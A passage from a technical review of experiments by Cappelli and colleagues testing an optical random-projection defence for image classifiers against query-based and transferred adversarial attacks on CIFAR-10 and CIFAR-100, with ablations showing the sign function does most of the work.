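Query attacks don't need U. Cappelli and colleagues tried three of them on a simulated version of the optical network, with an L∞ budget of 8/256 and up to 15,000 queries per image. The strongest, a search over combinations of pixel changes, fooled the undefended VGG-16 on every image it had classified correctly. With the defence, the attack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images. Against two attacks that estimate the gradient from queries, the defence lowered the success rate by 5 and 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1 point on CIFAR-100.

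The team removed parts of the defence to find out which ones provided the protection. Against the strongest attack, the sign function alone lowered the success rate by 20 points, and the random projection alone had almost no effect. Together they lowered it by 40 points. A digital chip could perform both steps, and keeping U secret doesn't help against an attacker who never uses it. The sign function probably also makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, as in the binarized and spiking networks where random searches missed them.

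The optical part helped even less against transferred examples. On CIFAR-10, the defended network kept 15 to 45 percentage points more accuracy than the plain one, but a network trained in the same unusual way without the projection did even better. In *ROPUST*, retraining an ordinary electronic classifier on clean images improved robustness to Square Attack as much as adding the optical device did, and Cappelli and colleagues could not explain why.
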